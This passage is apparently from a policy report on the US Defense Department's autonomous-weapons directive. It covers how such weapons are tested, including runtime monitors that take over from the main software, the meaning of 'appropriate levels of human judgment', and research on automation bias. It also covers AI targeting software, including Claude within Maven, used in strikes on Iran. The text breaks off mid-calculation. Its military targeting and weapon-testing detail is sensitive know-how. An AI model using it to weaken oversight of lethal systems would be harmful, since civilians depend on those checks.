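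The tests must also include analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, defines emergent behaviour as unexpected, unprogrammed patterns that arise when simple components interact. For example, two of the Army's drones might search neighbouring boxes and share their sightings. If one reports a doubtful match, the other's software might take the report as evidence and raise its own score for the vehicle. The first drone's software might then treat the higher score as independent confirmation, and the doubtful match would pass the threshold although neither drone had seen anything new. Testing one drone at a time would never reveal this, so the requirement gives testers a reason to run trials of whole groups. However, nobody can list all such behaviours in advance,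 and the directive does not specify how much analysis is enough.

If a weapon is changed after its first operational tests, it must undergo more testing to make sure the change hasn't weakened its critical safety features. Under the directive, the testing required depends partly on how the change affects the weapon's operating states. A drone's states might be transit, search, track, attack and return, and a "state transition matrix" describes which state can follow which. If an update adds a new state, such as waiting on the ground with the engine off, testers must examine how the drone behaves in it. If an update changes the matrix, for instance by letting the drone go straight from losing its link to attacking, the director of operational testing may order a retest of the whole system.

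This scheme suits conventional software better than machine learning. If engineers retrain the recognition software on new pictures, the drone may have the same states and transitions as before but attack different vehicles. Retraining still counts as a change that needs "appropriate" testing, but it would not trigger the clause on the matrix, which is the only one that mentions retesting the whole system.

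The directive also requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's AI on new data. Before fielding, the officials must verify that engineers can do so quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A faster fix leaves less time for testing. If the drone starts attacking a type of fire engine, commanders will want a fix within days, and no one could repeat a year of trials in that time. The directive therefore calls for using automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible and concentrating on the critical safety features.

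Finally, the service that owns the weapon has to monitor it after fielding and order new tests when its design or surroundings change. For example, the enemy might begin moving launchers on civilian lorries, so that the pictures used to train the software no longer resembled those the drone was taking. Engineers call this data drift, and the 2024 manual requires testing organisations to make it possible to detect it promptly. They also have to support ways to return a weapon to an earlier version or a safer mode when its performance becomes a problem.

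### How many trials would be enough?

The directive requires tests to meet a "sufficient standard consistent with the potential consequences" of a mistake, so a large missile needs stronger evidence than a small drone. It sets no maximum failure rate or minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. The glossary gives only the aim of "acceptable levels" of unintended engagements, and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering must oversee research priorities that include setting the minimum thresholds.

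There is a reasonable case for leaving the number out, since a single figure would be too strict for a jammer and too loose for a cruise missile. But without a number to compare the results with, an outsider who knew every test result still could not tell whether the officials had applied the directive correctly. "Acceptable" could also come to mean something different in war than in peacetime.

A number would still be hard to verify. Suppose the three officials wanted to be 95% confident that the drone attacks something it shouldn't on fewer than 1 in 1,000 flights. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* flights in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The Army needs enough flawless flights that a drone with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have had no more than a 5% chance of producing them:

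0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the officials would need about 3,000 test flights without a failure. If one flight failed, they would need roughly 4,700 in total. After 300 flights without a failure, they could be 95% confident only that the rate is below 1 in 100, and after 30, that it is below about 1 in 10.

Good drones would often fail this test. A drone with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half the target rate, would have only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 flights without a failure. To pass reliably, the Army would need a far better drone or many more flights.

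The calculation also assumes that each flight is an independent sample of the conditions the drone will meet in war. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains why such a sample is difficult to obtain. Weather, ground, vegetation, bystanders, friendly forces and enemy actions can combine into billions or trillions of situations. Repeating one situation many times shows how much the system's behavior varies in it, but little about the others. If the Army flew all 3,000 trials over open desert, its 1-in-1,000 result would apply only there. If it divided them equally among ten kinds of terrain, it would have 300 flights in each, enough to support a claim of 1 in 100 about any one of them.

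A smaller share of a weapon's target matches may be correct when more civilian vehicles are in the area, even if the software performs as before. If the software always recognises a launcher and mistakes an ordinary lorry for one 0.1% of the time, about 99% of its matches would be correct on a test range with one launcher and ten lorries. In a district with one launcher and a thousand lorries, it would produce on average one false match for every true one, so about half would be correct.

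An enemy makes the problem worse by choosing the conditions. Once someone discovers that a certain pattern of netting makes a lorry look like a launcher, the drone will meet that pattern far more often than it would by chance. Every drone carries the same software, so all of them will be vulnerable. Statistics from past trials can't show how well the drone will perform against a trick no one has tried yet. This is a good reason for the directive to require monitoring and rapid reprogramming as well as tests before fielding.

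### Test guidance since 2024

The directive's testing rules take up only about a page. The details are in other documents, not all of which are binding. According to a presentation by CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre, instructions and manuals set out what the Department requires, while guidebooks give practitioners guidance on how to do it.

The 2024 manual on operational testing is binding, and its most useful rule requires test data that the contractor never sees. The drone's contractor would train the software on one set of pictures, tune it on another and share a test set with the Army. The Army's testers would also need their own independent set, with no pictures in common with the others. It must include examples unlike the training data, such as launchers in snow if the training pictures came from summer. This stops a contractor from building software that does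 well only on the pictures used to develop it. The manual also directs testers to account for the possibility that training twice on the same data produces two different models, and that compressing a model to fit a small computer changes its performance.

The manual leaves out "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI" until the test methods for them mature. Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error with a reward for success, and generative AI includes the large language models behind chatbots. The directive's own testing rules still apply to a weapon that uses these techniques. If the Army used reinforcement learning to teach its drones to search as a group, its testers would still have to prove that the result was robust, but they would have no procedures in the manual to follow. In July 2026, the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*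 still listed the manual with no changes.

Two Department of Defense guidebooks followed in 2025. *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) came out in February and covers systems that use AI. The September guidebook covers autonomous systems, and in it the Department acknowledges that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, subjective or untestable. Some machine-learning components have no underlying physical model that would let engineers predict their output, so testers have to test the whole system. A weapon that keeps learning after delivery may "forget" rare but important situations because it spends most of its time on common ones. The Department does not claim that the guidebook's methods are sufficient to guarantee success.

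It mainly recommends combining several kinds of evidence, since no single method is enough. Testers begin with small experiments and simulations, then move to live trials of the complete system. They combine the results in an "assurance case", a structured argument that the weapon is safe and effective enough for a particular use. They can also add runtime assurance, in which a simpler and better understood program monitors the main one during a mission and takes over if the main one exceeds set limits. For the Army's drone, such a program could enforce the edge of the box and the forty-minute limit whatever the recognition software did. This seems a more promising way to satisfy the time-and-area rule than flying thousands of trials, because engineers can check a short program thoroughly. However, it would not stop the drone from attacking the wrong vehicle inside the box.

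The think tank CNAS (2025) also cautions that technical measures of a system's performance may not correspond directly to its performance in operations. An image-recognition program can score well on test images and still be of little use to a brigade if the operators don't trust it or can't understand its display.

The newest binding document is the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), issued in February 2026, which sets out procedures for testing systems against cyberattacks during development. According to Jamison's *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (2026), programmes must plan and fund these tests from early research through to updates after deployment, and the tests must show how well a system can prevent, detect and recover from an attack. The manual adds detail to the directive's requirement for repeated cyber testing,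 though it was not written specifically for autonomous weapons.

In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026), DOT&E, the operational testing office, announced that it would "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals. It plans to reduce or even eliminate the separation between contractor, developmental and operational tests. The office accepts that live trials in every combat scenario are "simply not feasible" and wants more simulation, continually checked against physical results.

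Merging the tests could help with the shortage of trials, because the Army might count flights from every stage towards its 3,000, provided the software had not changed much between stages. But the contractor and the independent testers could then end up working from the same data, which the 2024 manual's withheld test set is meant to prevent. If an overhaul kept that rule, merging the rest of the testing would lose little.

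### Who is left to check the tests?

Congress created the operational testing office in 1983, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. Under the directive, the office oversees standards for realistic trials, approves the operational test plans of major programmes and others on its oversight list, and directs much of the retesting after software changes. Before the 2025 cuts it had 82 civilian and 12 military staff, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). In a memo of 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut it by more than half, to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel, and ended its contractor support within seven days.

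Hegseth said he made the cuts because an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that did not help the Department deploy the best systems quickly. The military services have their own test teams, and the Department expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that it made no sense to gut the office responsible for making sure equipment is safe for the people who use it.

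The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined the results a year later. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the testing office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this raised the risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. Stopping work on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

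The office has recovered some of its posts. GAO's figures add up to 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The area responsible for land warfare went from 19 positions to 4 and then to 5. The oversight list also shrank, for several reasons, from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The office still had nearly four programmes for each civilian position, compared with about three before the cut.

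The first question for the Army's drone would be whether it was on that list. Staff at the office told GAO they worried the services might avoid some operational tests by using the "middle tier" of acquisition, a faster route for prototypes and rapid fielding. The directive does not allow the services to avoid testing autonomous weapons this way, because its testing rules apply on every route. But if the drone was neither a major programme nor on the list, the operational testing office would not have to approve the Army's test plan or evaluate the results. The Army would evaluate its own tests until the three officials reviewed them, which they would not have to do if the Deputy Secretary had waived the review.

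## What does "appropriate levels of human judgment" mean?

The directive's central standard, stated in a single sentence, is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's 2023 glossary defines 17 terms, including "fielding" and "operator", but not "appropriate" or "judgment".

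### A duty to design

The duty falls on the people who design and develop the weapon. They have to "allow" judgment but don't have to make sure that anyone exercises it. A munition with a clear display, a working video link and an abort switch could comply with this sentence even if its operator never looked at the screen.

The directive also requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates one of these weapons to do so "with appropriate care" and within the law of war, and the services must certify that operators have the training to exercise the required judgment. For weapons that use AI, the Department's ethical principles also require personnel to "exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care". This goes further than requiring that weapons allow human judgment, but it also leaves "appropriate" undefined.

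The judgment has to belong to commanders and operators. An engineer who sets how closely a shape must resemble a tank before the software attacks it also makes a judgment, perhaps a more consequential one than anyone at the front will make, but the standard doesn't mention engineers.

"The use of force" could mean one shot or a whole mission. A commander who sends a munition into a valley to look for tanks has decided to use force there without deciding to hit any particular tank. The checks before formal development support the wider meaning, because officials must verify that the design allows for judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon", so judgment during planning counts toward the standard.

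The 2012 text had "shall be designed" and the 2023 text has "will be designed". Human Rights Watch noted that "shall" indicates a legal obligation, and a Pentagon official replied that the change was only to match the Department's style guide. The guide does tell writers not to use "shall", so the edit probably did not change the requirement.

### Why the drafters chose it

The fullest official account of the phrase is the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. According to the paper, the group behind the 2012 directive considered how the Department had used autonomy before, what had gone wrong, and how it might use autonomy in future. The resulting requirement reflects "a deliberate decision to permit weapons that are programmed to make 'decisions'" about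 targeting. Horowitz, whose office rewrote the directive, adds that it deliberately leaves out any requirement for a "human in the loop".

These accounts suggest that the drafters wanted a rule that existing weapons could meet. The Phalanx gun had been able to fire by itself for three decades, and a rule requiring a person to approve each shot would have prohibited its automatic mode.

Saxon, who wrote a chapter on how the Department developed and interpreted the phrase, expects autonomous weapons to become so fast, and the pressure to exploit their speed so strong, that the standard will become "ineffective and irrelevant". For a gun that shoots down missiles, operators already exercise their judgment when they decide to switch on the automatic mode, rather than before each shot. The standard still applies, though a person decides less. Saxon's forecast is weaker for a weapon that spends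 most of its time looking for slow targets, because its operators may have minutes to intervene.

The 2023 revision kept the phrase unchanged. Scharre writes that it had become central to the American position at the UN, and that changing it would have been very significant.

### The official explanation

In the 2018 paper, the United States describes "appropriate" as a flexible term, because no single level of human judgment suits every context. The right level can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare, the domain (such as land, sea or air) and the situation. It can also vary between functions of the same weapon, since a computer may be better at tracking a missile and a person better at deciding whether to open fire. The paper gives Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot as examples where less human involvement is more appropriate, because these systems can hit incoming projectiles faster and more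 accurately than a human gunner.

The paper also distinguishes judgment from control. It gives the clearest official example of too little judgment: an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but approves each strike by reflex, only pressing a button whenever the machine recommends one. That operator would be exercising "little, if any, judgment over the use of force".

Automation can also take control away from people and still carry out what they want. The US Air Force has a system that takes over an aircraft when it is about to hit the ground, then returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. The pilot briefly loses control, but the system prevents a crash that the pilot did not intend.

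In a summary that many later writers have relied on, the Congressional Research Service says that human judgment requires broad human involvement in decisions about "how, when, where, and why" to use the weapon, but not manual control of it. Those decisions include a human determination that the weapon will be used lawfully and with care.

### From the engineer to the operator

Like the Army's launcher-hunting drone, a loitering munition that searches for one model of enemy tank needs senior approval because no person picks the individual target. People can still exercise judgment at four points.

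During design, engineers choose the training pictures and the match threshold, and decide whether to include a video link. During planning, a commander chooses the area, the time limit and the type of target, and considers which civilians might be there. At activation, someone decides that the plan still fits the facts, then launches the munition. During supervision, if the munition has a link, an operator can watch and call off the attack.

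Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* divides the same sequence among developers, commanders and operators. The article argues that operators in some ways have the least control of the three, although public debate tends to treat them as the main safeguard. They may be tired or overloaded, and the machine may act faster than they can follow. A commander who keeps the munition out of a village may protect more people than an operator with an abort switch. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, similarly urges the Department to define appropriate judgment across the whole engagement process instead of fixating on what an operator can do after activation.

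Horowitz uses several cases to consider how many of these points the standard requires. The Phalanx involves two human judgments, by the commander who authorises its use and the sailor who switches it to automatic. A future air-to-air missile that nobody can recall also involves two, by the commander who authorises the use of force and the pilot who launches it. His harder case is an uncrewed combat aircraft that has permission to attack enemy bombers in a war zone. A commander authorises the mission and the aircraft does the rest, including identifying bombers and launching missiles at them. Horowitz considers that enough human judgment if testing has shown that the aircraft can identify bombers accurately. His rule of thumb is that autonomy is easier to accept on a "cleaner" battlefield. He expects an autonomous ground tank to need much more human oversight, because it would meet a far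 wider variety of targets and circumstances.

### One munition, three missions

The same tank-hunting munition can be easy or very hard to justify, depending on where it goes and for how long.

First, a commander sends it over open desert for ten minutes. A photograph taken five minutes before launch shows a column of enemy tanks and no other vehicle within 20 kilometres. A lorry driving at 40 kilometres an hour would cover only 10 kilometres in the 15 minutes between the photograph and the end of the search, so what the commander knew at launch is likely to still be true at impact. The United States compares a weapon confined to an area that is itself a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters complex, with artillery fired at that area. This mission is similar, and one informed decision at launch looks like an appropriate level of judgment, since a live video link would add little.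 If the commander has chosen that particular column and the munition can find nothing else, the attack differs little from a semi-autonomous one.

Next, the commander sends the munition over a town, again for ten minutes. The software may recognise tanks just as well there, but a tank might be in an empty yard or outside a full hospital. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States accepts that the machine need not make that assessment, but if it doesn't, a person must. The commander could make it in advance if the residents had left and a strike on any tank in any street would be lawful. Otherwise, somebody needs to see what is around each tank before the munition hits it.

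Judgment only at launch therefore seems insufficient for an inhabited town. This conclusion comes mostly from the law of war, which would apply even without the directive. The directive adds that weapons must be designed to allow appropriate judgment. A munition without a video link does not let an operator exercise the judgment that the town requires, so the Army has to add a link or keep the munition away from such towns. A link that the enemy can jam only helps if the munition aborts its attack when it loses contact. Combatant commanders must also use weapons in line with their testing and approval. If the three senior officials approved the munition for deserts, a substantial change in where the Army intends to use it would require a new review.

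Finally, the commander wants to cover a front 100 kilometres wide for two days. A small munition cannot fly for that long, so suppose it waits on the ground between flights, or several take turns. At launch, the commander knows that the enemy has tanks of this model somewhere along the front. During the two days, the enemy may retreat through a column of refugees, friendly troops may capture some of the tanks and drive them home, or the two governments may agree on a truce.

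The United States says that even an attack on an authorised target can be "unintended" if the facts change significantly between authorisation and attack, for example because a cease-fire has just been negotiated. To prevent this, the directive requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area its users intend, or else stop or get further input from its operators. But the commander intends this mission to last two days along this front, so the rule does not exclude it.

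A reviewer would have good grounds to object under this standard, because a single decision would have to cover 48 hours of events that nobody could foresee. The directive would allow one official to insist on a recall signal and a fresh authorisation every hour, and another to approve the plan without them if the front ran through uninhabited land and no truce was expected.

### Is the term empty?

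Within days of the first version, Duck of Minerva's *Parsing the DoD's Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (2012) pointed out that the phrase "leaves a lot open to interpretation", particularly while people still disagreed about whether humans are worse than machines at deciding when to fire. Klare's *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment* (2023) observes that the Department left the phrase undefined in both 2012 and 2023, and that in the meantime the phrase let senior officials insist that the United States was not building "killer robots". Human Rights Watch complains that neither version makes clear what an appropriate level is or who will determine it.

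The second half of that complaint is only partly right. It applies more to exempt weapons, because the service that wants such a weapon largely decides for itself whether the design allows enough judgment. For a weapon that needs senior review, the three officials decide, and any of them can refuse.

Defenders reply that any fixed level would be wrong for many weapons. Phalanx crews could not defend a ship against more missiles than they could track if a person had to approve every shot, but if one approval at launch were always enough, the munition could search the inhabited town with nobody watching. Technology also changes what is sensible. CNAS's *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018) warns that the pace of change is a major problem for any regulation based on the technology of the day. For example, a 2012 rule about what software can recognise would have quickly become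 outdated.

This is a good argument against fixing the level, but it doesn't explain why the directive has no criteria for choosing one. The Department could let the level vary and still list what reviewers must weigh, such as the length of the search, the likely presence of civilians and whether anyone can recall the weapon.

"Reasonable care" in negligence law is no more precise than "appropriate levels of human judgment", but courts have applied it in thousands of published cases, and lawyers can usually predict how the next one will be decided. The directive has no such public record. Its standard does exclude designs that give commanders no real choice about when and where to use force and, according to the official explanation, approval by reflex. But outsiders have very little basis for judging cases that are neither clear failures nor clearly acceptable.

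### The rival standard

Many governments and campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", which would require people to control the weapon or each attack. Human Rights Watch wants states to ban weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without such control, as well as autonomous weapons that target people. It would allow other autonomous weapons only under meaningful human control.

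Its best argument is that control "encompasses both the mental judgment and the physical act" needed to prevent harm. Suppose the two governments agree on a truce in the thirtieth hour of the search along the front. The commander and everyone at headquarters may rightly judge that the attacks must stop, but without a way to recall the munition, they can't prevent it from attacking the next tank crew. An official could argue that the judgment at launch was sufficient under the directive, but it is much harder to argue that anyone still has control.

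The United States replies that control "is not, and should not be, an end in itself", and that what matters is whether force carries out human intentions. Armies have long used weapons that nobody steers after launch. Hellfire and Javelin missiles home in on targets that people have identified. The HARM anti-radar missile and the SMArt 155 artillery shell go further by sensing categories of target and guiding themselves to them. The United States argues that these weapons give states more control over the use of force because they are more likely to hit their intended targets. It adds that commanders and operators remain responsible for their decisions whether or not they can steer the weapon. Horowitz similarly objects to the phrase, which he thinks implies a level of supervision that many precision-guided weapons don't meet, let alone unguided ones such as ordinary shells, which can't be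 called back once fired.

These objections work well against a version of the standard that would require a person to control the weapon throughout its flight, but supporters need not ask for that. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes three forms of control that diplomats had come to recognise: limits on the weapon's parameters, limits on the environment of use, and human interaction with the weapon during use. Commanders can set the first two before launch. If those limits are tight enough to count as meaningful control, a missile with a few minutes of fuel and a known radar in front of it could pass, as could the munition over the desert. The rival standards would then be similar, differing mainly on weapons that search widely or for a long time.

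"Meaningful" needs as much explaining as "appropriate". Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, recommends that states adopt meaningful human control but calls it "useless, and potentially harmful, without further refinement". He refines it with a test based on time, geography and discernment. If discernment means telling a proper target from everything else, the test fits the three missions well. The desert mission raises no difficulty on any factor, the town raises one about discernment, and the front raises difficulties about time and geography. Somebody must still decide how long is too long, but the test at least makes reviewers consider the question.

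American practice and international opinion have diverged over the word "control". The 2012 directive referred to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", and the 2023 version refers to such parties interfering with the system's operation. A Pentagon official told Human Rights Watch that the Department had removed "control" for technical accuracy and because people kept asking how it differed from judgment. The word still appears in the 2023 glossary, which defines a weapon as semi-autonomous only if "operator control is retained" over the selection of targets.

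The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that more than 70 states at the UN talks in March 2026 supported a binding standard of either "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The second wording looks like a compromise, because it combines the American idea that the right level depends on context with the control that Washington has resisted. Control also has some support inside the US military. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues that the Department should adopt meaningful human control of AI.

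### "Always in the loop"

In June 2026, after President Trump had ordered the directive rewritten, a Defense Department official described it much more simply. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the official cited the directive to support the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop" whenever the military uses autonomous systems.

The 2023 text contains no such statement. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot can already attack under defined conditions without a person pulling the trigger for each shot.

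The official may have meant only that a person always decides to use the weapon. That could be true, but it would be equally true of the munition that searches a wide front for two days. Most people who hear that a human is in the loop probably imagine someone approving each target. The directive requires an operator to select the targets only for weapons described as semi-autonomous, and even then the operator may select a group of targets instead of each one.

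Horowitz would drop the phrase for this reason and have officials talk about human responsibility for the use of force, except when discussing nuclear weapons. There, the Department wanted to promise a human "in the loop" and did so explicitly. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping one for all actions critical to carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use.

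### How well do people supervise machines?

Adding an operator would improve the mission over the town only if the operator noticed the software's mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability warrants, makes that uncertain. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes an operator who is under fire, has been awake for 18 hours, and has seconds to confirm a target the system has already detected and classified. The article suggests that the operator's confirming click may reassure the public but may also become "a ritual".

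In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily people change their minds in response to a machine's advice. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which some or all of the aircraft's distinguishing features were hidden. They had seven or ten seconds to answer in each of these rounds.

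In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still undergoing it, and randomly varied whether the advice was right or wrong. In the control rounds, participants received no advice.

Participants changed their answers 23% of the time when they had the chance. With AI advice, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI, how familiar they were with it and whether they had used it. The estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the middle group as knowing enough to trust AI but too little to recognise its limits.

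People's confidence in their own ability also affected how often they switched. Those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% of the time for those who got every round right. People also deferred more to an adviser described as extensively tested, whether human or machine. That is sensible if the description is accurate, but a good test record could make operators less watchful.

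The 25% includes both people who corrected a mistake and people who abandoned a right answer, so these figures are not error rates. The high end of the curve rests on few people, since most participants scored far below the top of the index and only 25 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. The participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, and they gave their own answer before they saw the advice. An operator whose screen already has a box around a "tank" never forms that independent first opinion, and might defer more often than the participants did. The study is from 2023, when far fewer people had used AI regularly, so the share of the population at each point on the curve has probably changed.

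Even so, a short introductory course could make operators worse at supervising a weapon if a little familiarity makes people more trusting before greater knowledge makes them more careful.

In two incidents in 2003, Patriot batteries operated by trained soldiers shot at friendly aircraft and killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the incidents to an error in the automated system, made worse by a practice of defaulting to its automatic settings. The United States concluded in its 2018 paper that better training and closer adherence to procedures could prevent such mistakes. But if a unit's established practice is to trust the machine, following procedure may contribute to them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines Army and Navy air defence incidents alongside accidents with Teslas and airliners, and concludes that automation bias can lead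 even knowledgeable users into obvious errors. It recommends changes to design and organisational processes as well as training.

People make many mistakes on their own. Small Wars Journal quotes retired general John Murray on the Army's old test for young tank soldiers, who could pass as ready for battle if they told friend from foe on 80% of a set of flash cards. Good recognition software might easily beat that score. In the town example, the operator is there instead to notice the hospital behind the tank. To do that, the operator needs a picture wide enough to show the hospital and enough time to look at it, and the munition has to break off if the operator doesn't respond.

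## Does the directive cover AI software that recommends targets?

The directive mostly does not cover such software. The 2023 text excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so a program that finds, ranks and recommends targets but fires nothing is usually excluded. When the software is part of a weapon, the directive applies, but the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if an operator decides what to attack, so it needs no senior approval. The question became much more pressing on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel began striking Iran and American forces used such software to help hit about 1,000 targets in a day.

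### The same program in two places

The directive does not specify where a weapon system ends and other software begins. Its glossary only refers readers to a separate dictionary of military terms.

Suppose a program compares satellite pictures and draws a box around anything that resembles a missile launcher. If engineers build it into the control station of an armed drone, it has to go through the directive's usual tests, and its data sources must be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". If the same program runs on a server at headquarters and someone passes its results to the drone's crew, the Department can treat it as something other than a weapon system, in which case none of those rules apply, even though a mistake would kill the same people.

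Software inside a semi-autonomous weapon may point out possible targets and rank the ones an operator has selected. Headquarters software often ranks possible targets before anyone has selected them. The glossary's list of permitted tasks is explicitly incomplete, so this earlier ranking is probably acceptable too if a person then decides. The directive sets no minimum time for that decision and doesn't specify what the person must check.

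The directive also excludes cyber tools, even ones that act entirely on their own. A program that chose which enemy network to break into, and when, would need no approval under the directive, although a drone that chose which radar to hit would. Horowitz explained the exclusion to DefenseScoop on a call with reporters when the 2023 text took effect. He said he believed the 2012 directive had left cyber out too, that other policies already governed cyber systems, and that the Department did not think it necessary to add a requirement "at this time". Avoiding duplicate rules is sensible, but the argument holds only if those other policies are adequate, and it extends to targeting software only if other rules govern that software as closely.

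The law of war and the Department's AI principles do apply to targeting software. The 2024 manual on operational testing also covers AI-enabled systems, but it does not yet cover generative AI, which the Department has since added to its main targeting software.

### How the Maven Smart System works

That software is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Department. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the system as a single map that combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024, Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding the system 179 data sources.

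Maven's computer-vision models search the images and put a yellow box around each possible target. A user picks one, and the software compares the available aircraft and missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Department's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, and that people moved detections between them by hand. He also said that month that Maven generates courses of action for strike units, including the direction of attack and the munitions to use, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

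The large language model in Maven has been Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic. CSIS concludes that adding such models appears to let analysts question the data in ordinary language and have the model look for patterns across thousands of detections. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency estimated that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but these figures don't measure accuracy.

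Everything in this sequence before the order to strike is advice, so Maven used this way stays outside the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. If the Department let the software issue the order, Maven and the missiles together would select and engage targets without an operator. The 2023 text doesn't settle whether that combination would need senior review. An official could argue that it would, or that the missile is a semi-autonomous weapon and the software isn't a weapon.

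### What happened in Iran

Vision of Humanity, an online publication on peace and conflict, cites Central Command for the figure of 1,000 targets on the opening day. CSIS gives the number as more than 1,000 and calls it a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven.

The 1,000 figure is the number of targets that forces struck, but some accounts present it as the number that AI proposed. The Decoder, a technology news site, summarised the Washington Post as reporting that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Post relied on three people familiar with the system, according to the extract that OODA Loop published. A later article in The Decoder credited Claude with suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Guardian's claim that Palantir's system recommends weapons and uses automated reasoning to evaluate the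 legal grounds for a strike is about the whole system, not Claude. Defense One (2026) cautioned against treating the chatbot as the planner, since it is one part of Maven. The evidence supports the view that Maven, with Claude inside it, helped people find and rank targets, but it doesn't establish how many of the 1,000 the software found first.

On the same day, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. In March, Defense One reported 175 dead. Just Security reports that the weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, which no other country in the war is known to have.

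The best-supported explanation is that the target record was out of date. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that the Defense Intelligence Agency's "target coding" still labelled the building a military target when Central Command received the coding. The school had been fenced off from the neighbouring base at some point between 2013 and 2016. Satellite pictures showed that the watchtowers were gone and the site had three public entrances and a painted sports field. Investigators did not yet understand how the outdated data had reached Central Command.

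Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people working from that outdated information. Reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the label unless they compared new satellite photographs with older ones. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the analyst's note went unseen because the military's systems did not share information.

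The Department has been slow to explain the strike. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the site of the school. In mid-July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) cited three sources who said leaders had held off ordering the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had still not released its findings on 26 November, and lists over-reliance on AI among the causes that media reports have given. Over-reliance on AI may have been a cause, but there is much less public evidence for it than for the old record. Maven may have raised the site's priority or only displayed what the database contained.

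None of the tests the directive requires for a missile would have caught this mistake. The Tomahawk appears to have worked, and people had chosen the building it hit. If the Department had treated Maven as part of a weapon system, the rule on auditable data sources might have helped, because a reviewer who could see that the record was older than the fence would have had reason to ask for a new photograph. *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examines whether the strike violated the law of war.

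### How long could anyone look at each target?

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators' time to review each target is "exceedingly small". The exact amount depends on how many people reviewed targets and when they did the work. According to CSIS, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Corps' cell had about 20 people, while the earlier one drew on more than 2,000.

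Suppose a cell of 20 had to review 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and each person worked for 12 of them:

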